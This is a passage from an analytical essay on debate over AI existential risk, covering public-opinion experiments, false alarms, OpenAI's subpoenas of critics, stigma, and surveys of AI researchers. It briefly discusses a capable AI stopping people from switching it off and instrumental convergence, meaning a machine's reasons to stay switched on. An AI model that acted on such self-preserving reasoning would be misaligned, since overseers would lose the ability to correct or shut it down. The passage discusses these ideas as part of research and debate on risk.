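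Experiments can make the missing comparison, at least for public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and introductions from real articles in the style of the *New York Times*. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

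Headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first study they rose by 0.18. People in every group of the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

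One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The third study, which had more participants, found no such drop.

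So a few alarming headlines probably don't make ordinary readers care less about bias or deepfakes. But participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a legislator with one free afternoon has to choose which hearing to hold, and a foundation that funds one group may have to turn down another. The experiments didn't test such choices, and they measured the effect of a single reading rather than years of news coverage. To find out whether warnings divert money or legislative time, researchers would have to follow budgets and committee schedules.

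Price, a philosopher who co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, asks why people should not care about both kinds of danger, since the same regulators will have to deal with both. That is a good reason for the two camps to cooperate, but a foundation would still have to decide how to divide its money between them.

### The price of a false alarm

Many feared disasters never happen, as with recombinant DNA. Precautions against them still cost money, and some cause harm of their own. When an alarm proves false, people may also be slower to respond to the next one. Anyone who wants to restrict a useful technology should therefore have to show more than a possibility of harm.

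The best evidence for this argument comes from nuclear power. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany's decision to close nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. The economists estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution, and concluded that only someone who greatly overestimated the danger of nuclear accidents could think the closures worthwhile.

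Japan shut its reactors too, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people used less power and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014, slightly more than an earlier estimate of deaths from the evacuation.

These are estimates of what would have happened if the plants had kept running. Neither country acted on fear alone, since Germany had planned to give up nuclear power before the accident and Japan's reactors had real faults to correct. False reassurance can reduce trust just as false alarms can, and the safety myth probably also prolonged Japan's shutdown. People who had heard for decades that a severe accident was impossible had little reason to trust the next official who told them a reactor was safe.

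There is some evidence that false alarms have this effect. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. People know within hours whether a tornado has come, but they may lose patience with a warning about AI long before anyone can tell whether it was mistaken. The "permabears" whom Rajan described lost their audience in the same way.

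Some sceptics think an AI catastrophe would be easy to prevent. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer was not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from misuse. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a machine much better than people at planning and persuasion could stop them from switching it off. Their reply assumes that nobody took earlier opportunities to stop, so much of the disagreement is about how much notice people would get and whether they would act on it.

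Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject both alarm and complacency. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a new species. All three set out a broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace limited mostly by how fast people and organisations can change. They think that many AI executives ignore those limits, and that some of the industry's fiercest critics do too when they treat slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe.

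They also criticize people who want to keep existing institutions exactly as they are. One example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. If so, each year of delay leads to deaths that the cars would have prevented, though the people who die don't know they would have been saved and cannot complain.

### What a small chance is worth

Price thinks sceptics often forget a basic rule of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He calls this "big bang, low bar". The following arithmetic, which uses illustrative numbers, shows when the rule works.

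A warning can be sound even when the feared event is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units, and a precaution costing 5 units would certainly prevent the loss. The precaution prevents an average loss of 10 units, so it is worth taking. Yet 99 times out of 100 the disaster would not have happened anyway, and critics will say that the money was wasted.

The answer changes if the precaution usually fails. If it works one time in five, it saves only 2 units on average but costs 5. It would have to work more than half the time to be worthwhile. This was part of Ng's objection to early safety research.

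Suppose that 300 people each warn of a different disaster and each claims a 1 per cent chance. If every estimate were correct and the dangers were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 95 per cent. A listener who finds that implausible should conclude that most of the 300 are exaggerating. Say that 30 are right and the other 270 have found no danger.

| What the listener does | Cost | Average loss prevented | Net result |
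|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on one sound warning, with a precaution that always works | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Acts on one sound warning, with a precaution that works one time in five | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Acts on all 300 warnings | 1,500 | 300 | −1,200 |
| Spends 0.2 checking each argument, then acts on the 30 sound ones | 210 | 300 | +90 |
| Acts on the 30 most eminent speakers, if eminence has nothing to do with being right | 150 | 30 | −120 |

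The last three rows assume that precautions always work, and the fourth also assumes that checks are always accurate. Real checks are sometimes wrong, but they can still be very useful when warnings are easy to make and precautions take a lot of money or effort.

Price could fairly object that extinction is much worse than losing 1,000 units. If the loss were a million, acting on all 300 warnings would save 300,000 units for 1,500. But anyone could then justify almost any demand by describing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That is true of the claims, but the two sides disagree about whether to believe them.

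Sceptics can also question how much harm a precaution would do. A test before release may do little, but halting AI development for decades could delay medicines and other benefits that would save many lives. People who agree about the chance of disaster may therefore disagree about a ban. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favour measures that would help in many emergencies, such as better security for hospitals and power grids. These are easier to justify because they don't depend on picking the right warning out of the 300.

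### Judging the argument or the speaker

A busy official who can't study 300 arguments might listen to whoever has the most impressive position. Price's account of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how this can go wrong. In January 1986 engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's booster rockets, argued for hours against launching in freezing weather because the cold could stop the rubber seals from working. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the seven crew members died the next day.

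NASA's managers said they were aiming for a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated it at closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers had less authority than the managers but knew more about the seals, and anyone in the meeting could have examined their specific argument.

Status is even less help when eminent people disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award for their work on deep learning. Hinton thinks AI could wipe out humanity, and LeCun thinks such fears are overblown. Swoboda and colleagues observe that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

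An expert's reputation may also rest on work unrelated to AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many highly skilled researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were the least worried. This doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people worry, since people who are already worried are more likely to look them up. But a famous researcher who isn't worried may have considered the arguments and rejected them, or may never have read them, and asking for their reasons would show which.

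The reasons are also more open to testing than the heated debate suggests. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down arguments by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mostly over forecasts and causal claims, rather than values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects defences to keep pace with attacks, so that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine, because such control would require complex software that never fails.

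Podcast guests aren't a representative group, and the language models had to fill in premises that speakers left unstated. But the comparison shows listeners what evidence to look for. Evidence that defences are falling behind attacks should count against LeCun, whatever his reputation, and evidence that they are keeping up should count against Yampolskiy.

Credentials can still help an official decide whose argument to read first, and Price himself recommends listening to experts where one can identify them. But if officials judge by credentials instead of reading the arguments, a junior engineer with a good argument never gets a hearing.

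### From argument to "doomer"

Sceptics can reduce each of these arguments to a word, calling a warning "hype" if they think it is marketing, or the speaker a "doomer" if they think the warning will prove false. Before "doomer" became common in arguments about AI, people online used it for those who expected society to collapse. Some people now use it without much hostility. Krueger put it in the title of his memoir, Koçak and colleagues use it for one side of the debate, and Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, contrasts "boosters and doomers".

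Even when used neutrally, "doomer" groups together people who believe very different things. A researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and wants companies to publish their tests has little in common with someone who sees a 95 per cent chance and wants a worldwide ban. If both are called doomers, a critic can answer the researcher by pointing to the other person's more extreme view. In the example above, a 5 per cent chance would have justified spending up to 50 units.

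Officials have used the label together with real arguments. In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said they had predicted that one company's model would improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading models had stayed close together. Like Summers at Jackson Hole, Sacks gave a reason along with a label. His reason was a reasonable test of one prediction, but the label also covered plenty of worried people who had never made that prediction. Wiener's bottle factory example doesn't depend on one model pulling ahead, and neither does the danger of someone using AI to make a weapon.

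Sacks's later attack on Anthropic was more personal because it concerned the company's motives. TechCrunch pointed out that a clever plan to capture regulators probably wouldn't involve antagonising the federal government. Andreessen had gone further in 2023, when he wrote that concern about AI risk had developed into a cult. His firm later helped to fund Leading the Future, an industry campaign group that in the 2026 elections opposed candidates who favoured stricter AI laws. A politician who heard such language from wealthy donors had a reason to avoid the subject, whether or not the argument about bootleggers was sound.

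Critics on the left also shut down discussion of the subject in their own ways. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes the podcast host Will Menaker, who responded to a discussion of advanced AI by asking what would happen if China developed time travel first. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the debate to science fiction of the 1990s and call it a scandal that this "dream" still shapes the debate. Their essay makes a serious argument about how societies use technology, but I. J. Good had described an intelligence explosion decades before that fiction.

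Bareis and colleagues say that Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of US policymaking, but he had spent years attacking people who worried about it. Their broad category of powerful technologists with dramatic views about AI seems to have misled them by grouping together people on opposite sides of the debate about that risk.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Subpoenaing critics takes more effort and money than labelling them, but OpenAI did it to some of its critics in 2025. At least seven non-profits that had criticised the company received subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or give evidence, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk, who was suing over the company's move away from its non-profit origins.

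Nathan Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and worked on SB 53. *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Calvin as saying that a sheriff's deputy came to his door one evening as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports two subpoenas that August, one for Encode and one for Calvin personally. Among other things, OpenAI wanted all his private messages about SB 53. Calvin waited to speak out until the governor had signed the bill because he didn't want to distract from it.

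Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest or ties to its competitors, according to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He also said that serving a subpoena through a sheriff was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only sent comments on how to fit it together with other standards.

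Some of this is persuasive. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and a company is entitled to ask whether a rival is paying for the groups that criticise it in court. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed a lawyer's private messages about a state transparency law for a lawsuit over its corporate structure. OpenAI may have suspected that Musk was behind that campaign too, but it could have tested the suspicion with a narrower question about funding.

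The Midas Project, a watchdog group, received a nearly identical demand, which covered its communications with journalists. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* quotes its founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that the group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if asked. He said insurers had since refused to cover the group because of news about the dispute, and that making an organisation uninsurable was one way to constrain its speech. OpenAI may not have foreseen the insurers' response, which would be hard for a small group to ignore.

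Whether this was suppression depends on why OpenAI chose these groups. They had all criticised the company, but many had also commented on the restructuring at issue in the lawsuit. As with Martin's nuclear cases, it would help to compare them with similar organisations that were not critics. Kwon's explanation would be stronger if OpenAI had sent equally broad demands to organisations that were involved in the restructuring but had not criticised it.

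The subpoenas affected other people regardless of the motive behind them. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that they did not seem great, and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* later listed the subpoenas among the things that had unsettled leaders of non-profits and foundations. Those leaders control some of the money that critics of AI companies depend on.

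### Stigma against sceptics and developers

People who worry about AI can also penalise those who disagree. Yampolskiy, for example, uses the word "deniers". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, oliviahelens more mildly says that their essay is popular primarily because people would like it to be true. This resembles Bengio's old remark about science fiction, though oliviahelens then argues with the essay itself.

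Price comes close to the same line when he calls *Nature*'s dismissal of existential risk "little short of reckless". He is criticising what the editors published, and he explains why. But he also recommends being sceptical of experts who are too dismissive, and a researcher who doubts the risk might reasonably wonder how much doubt is allowed.

In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, told the National Conservatism conference in Washington that the world should shame and ostracise anyone trying to build superintelligence. He calls such developers "betrayers of our species" in the text of the speech, which he posted as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025).

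Miller argues that people pass moral judgement on other people rather than on abstract forces such as competition. Someone who says a company might kill everyone's children, yet stays on friendly terms with its staff, doesn't sound sincere. He also thinks laws tend to follow moral disgust, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. If AI research became shameful, he argues, talented people would leave, investors would withdraw and suppliers would refuse to deal with the companies. He wants the campaign to stay non-violent, and would welcome back anyone who left the industry and exposed what it was doing.

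This differs from mocking someone for a warning. Miller mainly targets people doing something he considers dangerous, and societies often condemn dangerous conduct. But he has also included people who merely defend the industry on social media, and condemning them would penalise an opinion. His method would work just as well against a harmless technology, because it depends on how disgusted people are rather than on how dangerous the technology is.

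Stigma could also drive away the AI company employees who care most about criticism. Miller has written that decades of stigma in fields such as his own left them with researchers who were unusually stubborn and hard to embarrass. He also condemns safety staff at AI companies, who are among the people best placed to notice and report a failed test.

Some people who share Miller's fears objected. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, liked the idea of reaching out to conservatives but thought much of the talk demonised anyone associated with building AI. In a related online argument, one participant brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. An OpenAI safety researcher replied that such comparisons made him not want to talk to the people making them. Others answered that strong language was proportionate if the company might kill everyone. That argument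 is consistent, but it persuades only people who already accept the estimate of the danger.

If Miller's campaign succeeded, Kuran's model suggests that some developers and sceptics would feign concern. People who were honestly worried would then find it harder to learn whether their critics had a good argument.

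## What surveys of AI researchers show

An anonymous survey may be the easiest way to learn what people think when they feign one opinion or hide another. Some insiders say that people in the AI industry hide a good deal of fear. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned in 2026 after working at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. Surveys can't establish whether this is true of a handful of executives, but they have reached thousands of researchers. To show that researchers hide their worries, a survey would have to compare what the same people say in private and in public, and the surveys published so far have mostly measured private views.

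### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, inviting people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results from 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts carried out the newest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

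Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". From 2022 each person also got a more direct question. The most general version was about the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI, and in 2023 AI Impacts added a version limited to the next 100 years.

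| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median answer to the general extinction question | Want society to give AI safety research more priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Not asked | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 72% |

The median doubled in the newest survey, but opinion changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 per cent. With the three versions of the question combined, about 47 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, compared with 51 per cent in 2024. About a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave at least 25 per cent.

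The estimates also depend on the question's wording. In 2023 the median was 5 per cent for the general question but 10 per cent for the version about losing control, even though the general question covers every catastrophe the other does. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the estimates are clearly rough.

In another study cited by Grace and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some rare events. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, doubts that her respondents wrote 5 per cent when they meant something tiny. She argues that someone who meant a ten-thousandth of a per cent would more naturally have written 0 or 1, and that many people gave figures well above 5.

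### What changed between 2016 and 2024

In 2016, the year the Luddite Award went to people who feared an AI apocalypse, the median researcher surveyed by AI Impacts put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI at 5 per cent. The median was still 5 per cent in October 2023, months after hundreds of experts had signed the statement on extinction risk. The average fell from 14 to 9 per cent between 2022 and 2023, while public warnings were increasing. Researchers' public statements seem to have changed far more than their survey answers.

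That is what we would expect if some of them had been keeping a worry to themselves. But a researcher who saw a 5 per cent chance of disaster several decades away might not have thought it worth mentioning. In 2016 the respondents as a group put even odds on machines outperforming people at every task by 2061. In the newest survey that date was 2042, and a closer date is a good reason to speak up even if the stigma hasn't changed.

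Most of them also worry more about other risks than about extinction. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent of the 2024 respondents thought AI-generated falsehoods such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. In a separate survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked to name their main concern in their own words, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4 per cent, so it may be less representative, but the two results are compatible because a person can see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and still name deepfakes as their main concern.

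Forecasts of AI risk depend heavily on the size of the disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 70 per cent. Yet in a 2022 exercise, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and AI experts put it at 3 per cent. A researcher who publicly scoffs at the idea of extinction may therefore be sincere and still be quite worried about smaller disasters.

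Despite their worry, researchers in the 2024 survey were divided on how fast AI should progress. Thirty-four per cent said faster progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34 per cent chose slower progress, and 29 per cent chose the current speed. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A different sample or a differently worded question could explain some of the difference.

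### Dietterich's refusal

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take the survey in 2023 after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He thought people could use almost any answer to such questions to support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted respondents were doing careful risk analysis, and wanted funders to pay for research that assessed each risk and benefit properly.

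Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts gets money from funders who also support campaigns on existential risk.

Dietterich is right that the question about long-run outcomes assumes a lot, but the direct questions about extinction do not, and their median answers were the same or higher. His point about risk analysis is harder to answer, and Grace largely accepts it. She calls the estimates rough and says they are a reason to study the danger, since they contradict the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

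His refusal also shows how the results could exaggerate the worry, if sceptics decline and worried people accept. About 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about half of those gave a chance of 5 per cent or more. So AI Impacts knows that roughly 7 or 8 per cent of the people it contacted hold that view, and has to infer what those who did not take part think.

Grace gives several reasons to believe that the researchers who did not respond are similar to those who did. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and offered payment, typically $50, so that people with no interest in the subject would also reply. Some 95 per cent of those who answered the first question reached the end, which suggests that the questions about extinction did not put many people off. About 15 per cent of those who opened the survey left without answering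 anything, but extinction was not mentioned until the third page.

Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Few campaigners would describe themselves that way, and these respondents' median was also 5 per cent, so activists are unlikely to have produced the headline figure. Some bias could remain. When AI Impacts later asked people why they had declined to take part, only 12 answered, but two of them said they did not want to help the kind of advocacy they expected the results to support.

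Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer strangers who ask her for more work. She suspected that busy senior people were missing from the results, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. This gap is more serious for the question of silence, since these employees have signed the strictest contracts and may have the most to hide.

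### Researchers who had not met the argument

Some researchers may also be silent about AI risk because they have given it little thought. In February and March 2022, Stanford postdoctoral researcher Gates (2022) interviewed 86 people with papers accepted at two leading conferences. The invitation didn't mention risk. About 76 per cent had heard of AI safety, but only 39 per cent had heard of AI alignment, the problem of building systems that do what people want. Most had never thought about what AI might look like in fifty years, and Gates noted that nothing in their jobs encouraged them to.

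Gates then put the main arguments to them. Many agreed that a highly intelligent system might not do exactly what its designers intended, partly because they had seen small versions of this in their own work. Fewer accepted that such a system would have reasons to stop people from switching it off. Some replied that designers would not build it that way, or that someone could always physically stop it. Gates often argued back, so some of the agreement may have been politeness. Even so, these people sound as if they were hearing an argument for the first time, and few sound as if they were finally admitting a fear.

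Severin Field conducted a more recent survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. About 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence", which refers to Bostrom's point that almost any goal would give a machine reasons to gather resources and stay switched on. In Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on because it can't fetch the coffee otherwise.

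Field writes in his abstract that 21 per cent of the experts had heard of the term. In his detailed results, however, 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Either way, most of these experts would have struggled to explain one of the main reasons for the worry.

Unfamiliarity is therefore a serious alternative to stigma as an explanation for silence. A researcher who has never encountered the argument has no private fear to conceal, so protecting whistleblowers or publishing a poll would not lead them to speak. Unfamiliarity also changes how we should read the 78 per cent, many of whom may have meant only that researchers ought to take safety seriously, as engineers in any field would. In the same survey, 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so at least a fifth of respondents must have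 agreed with both statements.

Field's evidence that unfamiliarity also causes scepticism is weaker. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated, and would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Field also had participants read a short passage, in some cases by Russell or Aschenbrenner, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a modest test, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

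Stigma and unfamiliarity can also reinforce each other. If senior researchers treat a subject as science fiction, they are unlikely to teach it, and their students may never learn enough to worry. One of Gates's interviewees had tried working on long-term safety and found it depressing because hardly anyone nearby was working on it.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

Detecting pluralistic ignorance requires asking people both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. AI Impacts came closest when it asked to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI" came from misunderstanding AI research. In 2023, 55 per cent of the 671 people asked this question answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Yet in the same survey, nearly half of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or more.

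Respondents who gave high estimates may have thought that their own worry was well founded but that other people's was confused. If so, they had a reason to keep quiet, because listeners might assume they were confused too. But the question did not specify which people's concerns it covered, and Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents were thinking of the general public. Gates's interviewees also complained that the public pictured the Terminator.

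Gates also asked researchers what opinions their colleagues held, but the talk gives no results for that question. The subject has generally been neglected, though a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists by Julian Michael and colleagues partly covered it. In that survey, 36 per cent thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and respondents also predicted how others in the field would answer some of the questions. Nobody seems to have repeated this with AI researchers in general since ChatGPT made the risk a public issue.

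Newer studies have made it easier for experts to answer honestly, but they haven't measured how much this changes the answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) consulted 272 experts, including policy advisers as well as AI researchers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the experts rated 24 risks anonymously over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds, a method that limits the pressure to conform. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The study can't show whether anonymity affected these ratings, because no experts gave theirs under their own names for comparison.

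AIWI's survey of AI company staff about barriers to speaking up should provide more direct evidence when the results appear. But people who say they feel unable to speak may differ in what they would say if they could.

### Asking without learning anyone's answer

In the introduction to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts promised to keep responses anonymous in the published data, but it also named Grace as the person who would control that data. Respondents who didn't trust the promise might still have given safe answers.

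A list experiment avoids this problem because respondents report only how many statements they agree with, and never which ones. Suppose we divide 1,000 AI researchers at random into two groups of 500. One group sees three harmless statements:

- I reviewed a paper this month.
- I have changed research topic in the past five years.
- I would rather work from home.

The other group sees the same three and a fourth, "I am seriously worried that AI could cause human extinction." If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 1.9, the extra 0.4 must come from the fourth statement, so about 40 per cent of researchers are seriously worried. We could then ask a similar group directly whether they are seriously worried, with their names attached to their answers. If only 25 per cent said yes, about 15 per cent of researchers would be hiding their worry. If 50 per cent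 said yes, some would be pretending to be worried, as Kuran's model predicts for places where worry is respectable.

The method protects people but makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each group, the estimate of 40 per cent would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. With a sample the size of Field's, the margin would be about 35 points, which is too wide to be useful. Researchers must also choose the harmless statements carefully, because anyone who agrees with all four reveals their view.

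None of the surveys described here used a list experiment, and no one appears to have published one on whether AI researchers hide their worries. Since 2023, AI Impacts has had enough respondents to run one.

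## Effects on oversight and safety research

Until someone runs a list experiment, nobody can say how many AI researchers hide worries about AI's dangers. If many do, their silence probably affects which research gets done and what regulators learn about the technology.

Stigma could weaken oversight and safety research in four ways. Students who hear senior researchers laugh at a subject may choose another, which leaves the subject with few specialists. Researchers who do choose it may reword their proposals or drop the parts likely to cause trouble. Regulators may never learn of a risk or prepare for it, as with the missing accident plans in Japan. Public debate is then left to those still willing to take part, who may have less expertise or just less to lose.

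People with less to lose can still be right. Chargaff, for example, had retired by the time he attacked genetic engineering, and he knew a great deal about DNA. But a regulator who hears mostly from retired professors, campaigners and anonymous staff will miss much of what people in mid-career have seen.

### The grants that Congress attacked

The best direct evidence that controversy changes research comes from a dispute over studies of sex. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. In October members of Congress questioned the NIH's director about ten grants. Afterwards a committee staffer accidentally sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants, held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later claimed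 to have written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant on it, judged them all scientifically sound and cancelled none.

In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner examined how researchers responded after their grants came under attack. She interviewed 30 of them, then surveyed all 162. Of the 82 who replied, 51 per cent said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their NIH applications. One respondent wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'."

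About a quarter went further. Seventeen per cent dropped a study or chose not to renew it, and 7 per cent redesigned their research to make it less politically sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences. Four of the 82 changed careers. Two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research. About 10 per cent said the attack had made them more committed to their work, but even they censored themselves.

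Although 71 per cent of respondents agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, only 34 per cent thought it had hurt their own chances of NIH funding. Kempner argues that they expected to keep their funding because they had learned what to leave out.

Most considered the rewording cosmetic, but it made some studies harder to find in the NIH's public database, which people searched by keyword. Politicians' efforts to find out how the NIH spent public money had therefore made that spending harder to track. Kempner herself could not use the database to check whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen.

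The NIH disputed part of this. Its acting director, Raynard Kington, said in Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?* that support for the research had not changed and that the agency had not encouraged applicants to alter their wording. But researchers told Kempner that NIH project officers often recommended doing so. Kington may not have known what individual officers were advising.

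Kempner did not claim to have proved that the controversy caused the changes. She asked people to recall decisions from two or three years earlier, and she had no comparison group of similar researchers whom nobody had attacked. Some of those researchers might also have trimmed their proposals, since applicants try to guess what a funder wants. Half the people she surveyed did not reply, which could have biased the results in either direction. Three refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were eager to talk. She also surveyed only people who had already won grants, so her figures leave out any student who read about the list and picked another subject.

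### How researchers learn what to avoid

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier study by Kempner that comes closer to explaining how such a student might decide. In 2002 and 2003, Kempner and her colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious US universities, in fields from neuroscience to sociology. The researchers said that unwritten rules limited their work more often than laws or official guidelines did. They had usually learned these rules when someone attacked them or a colleague, and the story then spread as a warning.

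Some alcohol researchers, for instance, wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation. They held back because many Americans, influenced by Alcoholics Anonymous, accepted only lifelong abstinence. Kempner chose the fields to show the range of such experiences, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common they are.

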